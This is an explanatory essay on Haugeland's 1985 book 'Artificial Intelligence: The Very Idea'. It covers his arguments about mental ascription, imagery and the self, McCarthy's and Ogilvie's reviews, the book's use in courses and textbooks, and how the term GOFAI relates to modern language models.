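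These ascriptions come in sets, because no single belief explains what a person does without assumptions about the person's other beliefs. *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on Haugeland's 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language*, gives the example of someone who lies down in the middle of the road. The person may be tired, may be protesting against heavy lorries, or may think they are a strip of asphalt. Tiredness is a plausible explanation if the person also believes that the road is a bedroom.

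Haugeland then applies the schema to a machine. His imaginary Supertrap snaps shut when mice nibble its bait, strikes matches when mice soaked in gasoline are near, and topples dictionaries onto mice. The three actions have little in common physically, but they make sense together if the trap's goal is dead mice. Ascribing that goal to an ordinary mousetrap would predict nothing that the spring doesn't already explain, but ascribing it to the Supertrap gives some reason to expect a fourth way of killing mice. If the trap spares a cat that reeks of gasoline, one starts to wonder what it believes about cats. Haugeland calls this sort of wondering "semantic intrigue".

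The schema gives no reason to think that machines can't have minds, since, as Haugeland points out, it constrains which mental states to ascribe to a system but not which systems should have them. The Supertrap qualifies for mental states easily, perhaps too easily, since an engineer could have just put three separate devices in one box. The programs of 1985 are weaker candidates because they gave an observer little basis for ascribing mental states. SHRDLU's goals, for example, were whatever the user had last typed. A program that reads stories also has to ascribe mental states to the characters itself. This raises the problem of relevance again, because almost any belief or desire could explain why a character sat down.

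### Mental images

GOFAI treats thoughts as compounds of digital symbols. But many people, when asked how many windows their house has, seem to picture the house and count the windows. If some thinking consists of manipulating mental images that change continuously, then that thinking isn't the manipulation of digital symbols.

Experiments in the 1970s had provided evidence on this beyond introspection. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight people 1,600 pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes, and asked whether the objects in each pair were the same or mirror images. One object was usually at a different angle from the other. The participants took about a second when the angles matched, and roughly one more second for every 60 degrees of difference, as if they were turning one object in their heads at a steady speed. The textbook chapter *Mental imagery* describes a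 1973 study by Lynn Cooper and Shepard that also found that larger rotations took longer. It adds that Stephen Kosslyn, who had people memorise a map, found that the size of an imagined picture affected how quickly they could move around it in memory.

These results don't show that there are pictures in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes the experience of seeming to see something from the inner representation that produces it, which may or may not be like a picture. A program that stored an object as a list of coordinates and turned it by arithmetic, five degrees at a time, would also take longer over larger angles, as people do. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested that people know how long real objects take to turn and unconsciously reproduce those times.

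Still, GOFAI doesn't predict the timing. The same program could turn the object through any angle in one step, so a defender has to explain why people would use the slow method. That question about how people think is unsettled, and the answer could be a problem for GOFAI as a theory of the human mind without preventing anyone from building an intelligent machine. This would matter more to Haugeland than to McCarthy, because Haugeland is interested in AI as a theory of people.

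### Feelings and the self

The last chapter also lists feelings and ego involvement (having a self that is at stake in what happens) among the differences between people and programs. Haugeland had argued in 1979 that understanding language depends on both. According to Lancaster University, he held that an account of how people understand what others say can't separate thought from emotion.

Haugeland tells of a friend whose pet rat followed her around campus. When a dog frightened it, the rat fled so far up the inside of her jeans that she could have crushed it by taking a step. She had to take the jeans down in public, "very sheepishly", to get it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", and different ones suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argues that a translator can choose correctly only by appreciating that the incident was embarrassing,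 which requires having a self to compromise.

Understanding Haugeland's version of a fable by Aesop requires more than finding the right word. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake bites the farmer's animals and nearly ruins the farm. The farmer then brings sweetmeats and proposes that they be friends, since they are now even. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail. A reader who only compared the injuries on each side might agree with the farmer, because seeing why the snake is right requires knowing what it is to lose something that can't be replaced.

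Haugeland argues briefly on page 240 that ego involvement may be integral to understanding and that it requires a concept of oneself, as Bojadžiev summarises it in *Meaning, Understanding, Self-Reference* (1991). The idea goes back to Haugeland's 1979 remark that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn".

Bojadžiev thinks programs could have a self-concept. Drawing on work by the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, he describes three ways a system can refer to itself, by recognising its own name, its internal structure, or itself as one thing among others in the world. Programs can do at least some of this. But a payroll program can have an entry for itself without caring whether anyone deletes it. In Haugeland's argument, a self-concept is necessary but not sufficient for ego involvement, so Bojadžiev has answered only the easier part of that argument.

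This doubt is the closest in the chapter to an argument of principle, since it would apply to any machine without a self, however well programmed. But Haugeland qualifies it with "may", and in 1985 he had not yet ruled out that someone could build a machine with a self.

Haugeland didn't think that being manufactured would prevent a machine from having real intelligence. On page 255 he compares simulated diamonds, which are imitations made of something else, such as glass, with synthetic diamonds, which are real diamonds made in a factory. AI in his sense aims at the synthetic kind, so he thinks "synthetic intelligence" would be a better name. The comparison is useful for separating where a thing comes from and what it is, but it doesn't help anyone tell which kind of intelligence a given machine has. A chemist can check that a stone is crystalline carbon, but there is no agreed account of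 what intelligence consists of, and whether it includes a self is part of the dispute.

### Systems that learn

Computers can now deal with the box in the pen, but not in the way GOFAI's researchers had planned. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of similar puzzles, such as working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". By 2019 the best language models got more than 90 percent of such puzzles right. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, accepts that current models meet the language challenges Haugeland set.

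Nobody writes the rules or stereotypes for large language models. A model learns from billions or even trillions of words and word fragments, and training adjusts its numerical parameters until it predicts text well. The surrounding words affect how it processes "pen", in ways learned from an enormous number of other sentences, and it doesn't go through a list of facts about pens. So relevance was not an obstacle to computers as such, and Haugeland was right to be cautious about arguments of principle. He also seems to have been right that hand-written symbol systems were the wrong way to deal with relevance.

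Haugeland looks less right about the doubt he considered deeper. In 2006 he said that neither language nor practical skills could be what they are without the other. But language models became fluent mostly by learning from text, with no body and no practice at knitting or riding a bicycle. The models may benefit at second hand from the skills of the people who wrote the text, but a system evidently doesn't need those skills itself to talk sensibly about boxes and pens.

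Success at spatial puzzles would be weaker evidence about mental images. A model that can write and run a short program can rotate a shape through any angle by multiplying its coordinates, and get exactly the right answer without picturing anything. Shepard and Metzler's evidence for images was the time people took, which can't be inferred from a correct answer.

Lemelin argues that the doubt about the self survives. He reads Haugeland's point through Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who made care the basic structure of human existence. On this reading, giving a damn is a condition of understanding anything at all, not a component that engineers could add to a system that already half understands. A model that doesn't care would therefore understand nothing, however well it performs.

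This protects the doubt from the evidence, but it also changes the doubt. In 1979 Haugeland recommended language as a test of intelligence because one can check whether a machine given a text can answer the questions that competent people could answer from it. He expected a machine without a self to fail on stories like the one about the rat. If a model picks the German word for "bashful" and explains why the snake refused the sweetmeats, either it has something like a self or the test doesn't require one. Lemelin's defence drops the prediction that such machines will perform badly and maintains that performing well isn't enough. That makes it a hollow shell argument, the kind that Haugeland thought less likely to succeed against AI.

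## What reviewers and AI researchers said, and how the book became a standard text

John Ogilvie and John McCarthy both worked with computers (Ogilvie was at the Modula Corporation in Provo, Utah), and they cared more about how well the book described AI than about Haugeland's doubt about the self, which neither took up. Both broadly thought that Haugeland explained the ideas behind AI very well but gave little sense of the research.

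### Ogilvie's review

Ogilvie thought Haugeland had met his three aims "quite well", at least for readers who accept his definition of AI. He found the discussion clear, concrete and accurate, even though a definition as dramatic as "machines with minds" could have led to abstruse speculation. He read Haugeland as neither for nor against AI, holding that it rests on some very good ideas that may or may not be correct.

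Ogilvie liked the chapter on computer architecture best and wrote that its overview of the five designs "could not be better". That chapter ends by leaving the mind's own architecture for cognitive scientists to discover, and he expected the next one to describe their current work on knowledge representation, which concerns how a program should store what it knows. Haugeland instead discusses early translation programs, as well as GPS and SHRDLU, the newest of which was about fifteen years old when the book came out.

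A single footnote covers most of the work that Ogilvie missed. In it, Haugeland groups Schank's scripts and Minsky's frames with the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's schemata and the philosopher Edmund Husserl's noemata, and calls them all "linked stereotypes". Each is meant to explain how people or programs fill in what nobody has mentioned. But a researcher can program a script and test it, for example on a story about a buffet, where customers don't order. A noema is roughly an object as a person takes it to be, and Husserl had no program in mind.

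This is a fair complaint, because Haugeland's doubts about common sense depend partly on how well such structures work. Ogilvie was also disappointed that the chapter on semantics mentions neither Schank nor anyone else who worked on language understanding. That omission is easier to defend. Schank had proposed a notation that represents "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary received a book from John" in almost the same way. The notation would have been a good example of symbols that aren't English words, but it doesn't explain what makes any symbol stand for Mary.

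### McCarthy changes his verdict

McCarthy worked on his review for at least eleven weeks. In his notes of 18 December 1986, he gave no overall verdict but objected that the book ignores logic and is "misleadingly non-technical". He also acknowledged that AI was hard for anyone to summarise, and suggested that doing so might be like summarising atomic physics in 1910, a year before Ernest Rutherford proposed the atomic nucleus.

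In the draft of 25 January 1987, McCarthy says that Haugeland has got the "very idea" essentially correct. His main reservation is that avoiding technicalities limits a discussion of AI as severely as it would limit one of quantum mechanics, a fault he found in almost everything philosophers wrote about AI. In the draft of 8 February, he keeps this verdict and adds that the book's biggest weakness is perhaps how little it shows of AI as a research activity. He says AI researchers rarely ask what intelligence is and spend most of their time on how to make computers do something in particular.

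McCarthy's draft of 6 March begins, "Alas, John Haugeland has got the *Very Idea* wrong". McCarthy still calls the book excellent because it gets many things right, Haugeland is fair-minded, and he explains how AI is connected with older philosophical issues.

McCarthy's view changed less than it appears. In December he had already denied that GOFAI rests on the theory that intelligence is computation, so he held his main objection before he wrote "essentially correct". By March he gave it much more weight. He may still not have settled the matter, since the January paragraph remains in the March file, below the new text.

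### Is AI computer science or biology?

In March, McCarthy listed three mistakes. The first is that Haugeland treats AI as a branch of biology, concerned with how people think. McCarthy considers it a branch of computer science, concerned with how a machine should decide how to achieve goals when its information and computing resources are limited.

McCarthy compares it to linear programming, a method for finding the best choice when the goal and the limits are all simple sums. Suppose a bakery earns £3 on a cake and £2 on a loaf, has oven space for four items, and has sugar for only three cakes. It earns the most, £11, by baking three cakes and one loaf. Nobody would object that bakers don't think that way. McCarthy says that if all goals came in this form, AI would be part of linear programming. Most don't, so AI researchers also have to study how to recognise patterns, search for a plan,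 store information and draw conclusions from it.

Haugeland could answer that he said at the start which idea of AI he would discuss, and that choosing one idea isn't the same as getting AI wrong. But he also thought that no other kind of AI had any theoretical interest. McCarthy's comparison is a good reply to this, because a general account of which problems need which methods would be an interesting theory even if no human used the methods.

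McCarthy also concedes that AI and the study of human thought are related, because certain problems require certain methods, whoever is solving them. If nobody can play chess well without looking ahead, for instance, then a theory of chess programs is also a partial theory of chess players. This argument only helps where few methods would work. Computers and schoolchildren both multiply correctly, but they use different methods, since computers work in binary.

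Another of the three mistakes is the omission of expert systems. McCarthy saw that this follows from the first, since Haugeland left them out because they were not intended as psychology. The same answer covers both, but Haugeland lost some useful evidence by leaving them out. In 1984 McCarthy had described how MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for infections, would deal with cholera. It would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline, which would kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died long before the course ended. MYCIN had hundreds of specialists' rules but no information that patients can die, so it is a good program for examining how far rules can go without common sense.

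### Telling a program something

The remaining mistake is that Haugeland doesn't discuss mathematical logic as a way for a machine to represent facts about the world and the results of its actions. McCarthy valued logic because it is modular. People can use a fact they got from someone long dead who had no idea how they would use it. He thought logic gave AI a chance of matching this, because a program can store a sentence before anyone knows which problem it will help solve.

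The drafts give an example of a program that couldn't do this. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote programs that learned to play checkers. They scored a position by adding up features such as the number of kings, the number of single men and control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. They learned by replaying masters' games and adjusting the weights until the masters' moves scored well.

Checkers books also contain advice that doesn't fit easily into such a sum. One king can pin two of the opponent's single men against the edge of the board, so that neither can advance without the king capturing it. If each side has six pieces, a simple count makes them equal, but a king holding two men leaves five against four on the rest of the board. Once the other men have all become kings, the side with five can force exchanges and win. The win may be thirty moves away, too far for the program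 to look ahead.

A programmer could easily add a term for pinned men, but McCarthy wrote that teaching a program this way would be like "education by brain surgery". He wanted a program that anyone could tell about the trick without knowing how the program worked.

Haugeland's declared scope doesn't justify this omission. He told Pagondiotis in 2006 that formal logic, which people had associated with reasoning since Aristotle, made it plausible that symbol manipulation in general could be thinking. So logic belongs in an account of GOFAI even for a reader interested only in people.

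It is less clear that AI needed logic in the way McCarthy thought. A user can now explain the trick with the king to a large language model in ordinary English and ask it to improve a checkers program accordingly. The model takes in new information without anyone translating it into logic. McCarthy also thought a good program for the board game go would have to divide the position into parts, analyse them separately and work out how they interact. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by combining search with neural networks that had learned to judge whole positions. The networks may have learned to divide up the board, but nobody programmed them to.

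McCarthy's praise is as specific as his criticism. He called the book's treatment of the frame problem "reasonable", which means something from one of the two people who named it. He had once hoped that philosophers would do work useful to AI and had largely given up. He didn't think Haugeland's book offered any help either, but he found more understanding in it than in earlier philosophers' attempts, except perhaps Aaron Sloman's *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978). Within the limits he "implicitly sets for himself", McCarthy wrote, Haugeland does "a marvelous job". (The limits were fairly explicit, and McCarthy had copied out the page that states them.)

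### Other reviews, editions and courses

Reviewers from several fields wrote about the book. André Vellino reviewed it in the research journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1986, and Alex Andrew reviewed it in *Robotica* in 1987. In 1988, Andy Clark wrote a seven-page review in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, and Barbara Von Eckardt reviewed the book in *The Philosophical Review*. Karen Neander and Ira Pohl also reviewed it that year in journals of philosophy and logic.

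Penguin Random House advertises the paperback with a line from *Contemporary Psychology* calling the book "delightfully well written" and one from the *Times Literary Supplement* praising its summaries of "hot topics in AI research". Publishers choose such lines to sell books, so they aren't a fair sample of opinion. Unlike the *Times Literary Supplement*, Ogilvie and McCarthy both thought the book lacked current research. Perhaps it looked more up to date to people outside the field.

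MIT Press published Haugeland's book in paperback in January 1989, and the Paris publisher Odile Jacob released a French translation by Jacqueline Henry that March.

Teachers have used the book in both computing and philosophy. The Open University ran *Natural and artificial intelligence*, a third-level computing module, from 2007 to 2014. Part of it is now a free course, *Machines, minds and computers* (2016), which traces the idea that thought is computation from the seventeenth century onwards, much as Haugeland's first chapter does. The course then uses Haugeland's definition of a computer and examines what "interpreted", "automatic" and "formal system" each mean. His book is one of three works on its further reading list.

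Students in the philosophy course at Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi read Haugeland when the course turns from minds to machines. They first read Plato, Aristotle, Descartes, Hume, Gilbert Ryle and Hilary Putnam on the mind, and after Haugeland they go on to Turing's papers, Searle's Chinese room and Dennett. The two courses show that the book works for students who come to the subject from opposite directions, though they can't show how widely teachers have used it.

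### A definition in the leading textbook

Many AI students have met Haugeland through one sentence quoted in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. More than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first edition by the time the second appeared in 2003. The second edition quotes eight definitions of AI, and Haugeland's comes first, "the exciting new effort to make computers think". Russell and Norvig sort the definitions by whether AI is about thought or behaviour, and by whether success means resembling people or being rational, which roughly means doing the right thing given what one knows.

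| | Resembling people | Being rational |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Solving a puzzle by the steps a person would take | Drawing only valid conclusions |
| Behaviour | Passing for a person in a typed conversation | Acting so as to achieve the best expected outcome |

Haugeland's definition is listed under systems that think like humans. Russell and Norvig quote it again in the *Introduction* chapter of the third edition (2010) and explain the approach. Newell and Simon, for example, weren't content for their General Problem Solver (GPS) to solve problems correctly. They also compared its steps with those people took on the same problems.

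Russell and Norvig prefer the bottom right. One reason is that drawing conclusions is only one way of acting well, since someone who touches a hot stove does better to pull away at once than to deliberate. Another is that rationality has an exact mathematical definition, while human behaviour is adapted to one particular environment. They leave the study of how people think to other books, so students came to know Haugeland's sentence as an example of an approach their textbook doesn't take.

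The fourth edition (2020) keeps the two distinctions, but its section *What Is AI?* no longer quotes the eight definitions. Russell and Norvig write there that the rational-agent approach has prevailed for most of the field's history. They are hardly neutral, since they organised their book around that approach. But if they are right, McCarthy's description of what most AI researchers were doing was more accurate than Haugeland's.

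### What people mean by GOFAI

The term GOFAI has become more widely known than the theory it named. Haugeland told Pagondiotis that he called the approach "good old-fashioned" because its dominance was already waning by the mid-1980s. Many younger scientists were turning to connectionism, which uses networks of simple units whose connections change with training. The name made it easy to treat all earlier AI work as a single school.

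Haugeland's GOFAI was a theory about people, but many of the researchers whose work is now called GOFAI weren't trying to explain people. McCarthy, for example, spent decades working on logic and symbols. Calling his work GOFAI in Haugeland's sense would tie it to a theory that he thought was substantially true but unnecessary for AI.

Critics of AI have also used the term GOFAI more narrowly, for programs that reason logically from stored facts and rules. In a later chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig reply that this definition fits only the simplest kind of logical program, and that programs that reason with probabilities cope better with incomplete information. An argument against GOFAI in this sense is therefore an argument against one way of programming computers.

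The word "GOFAI" also doesn't fit all early AI research. Samuel's checkers programs date from the 1950s, but they improved by adjusting numerical weights, which is closer to how neural networks learn than to logical inference. Some methods from GOFAI's heyday are still in everyday use, such as the search that navigation programs use to find routes. The word is clear enough when it refers to the theory on page 113 of Haugeland's book, but it describes thirty years of research poorly.

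### Haugeland's later judgement

By 2006 Haugeland had concluded that GOFAI, the symbol-manipulation paradigm, had looked promising at the outset but "was in fact misguided". He used "paradigm" in the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's sense, roughly a shared framework that guides what a field works on. He thought GOFAI had dominated AI, cognitive psychology and even linguistics for about a quarter of a century.

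Haugeland thought symbolic AI's inability to deal with perception and sophisticated skills counted against it more than combinatorial explosion did. He was following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, AI's best-known critic, on this point. Haugeland had come to reject Descartes' view that people are essentially thinking things. He argued that much of our grasp of the world is know-how, such as being able to knit or eat with a knife and fork, rather than beliefs that symbols could express. He added that even mastering a vocabulary requires skill.

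That last point resembles Lewis Carroll's regress, and a defender of GOFAI can answer, as McCarthy did, that the machinery applies the rules. Haugeland's examples of bodily skill support his conclusion better, because knitting doesn't look like symbol manipulation at any level.

His judgement also does not undermine McCarthy's version of AI, which needs only the claim that computers can produce intelligent behaviour. Today's neural networks run on ordinary computers, so any intelligent behaviour they produce is computed, whether or not people think by manipulating symbols. The success of language models therefore supports the claim McCarthy thought AI depends on, but not the one Haugeland thought it depends on.

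Philosophers still draw on Haugeland when they write about newer systems. *Mind Design III* (2023) updates the anthology he first edited in 1981, and the publisher's description mentions driverless cars and ChatGPT. Lemelin's 2025 article on language models uses Haugeland's claim that computers don't give a damn. That claim doesn't depend on GOFAI being true or on a machine being programmed with rules.
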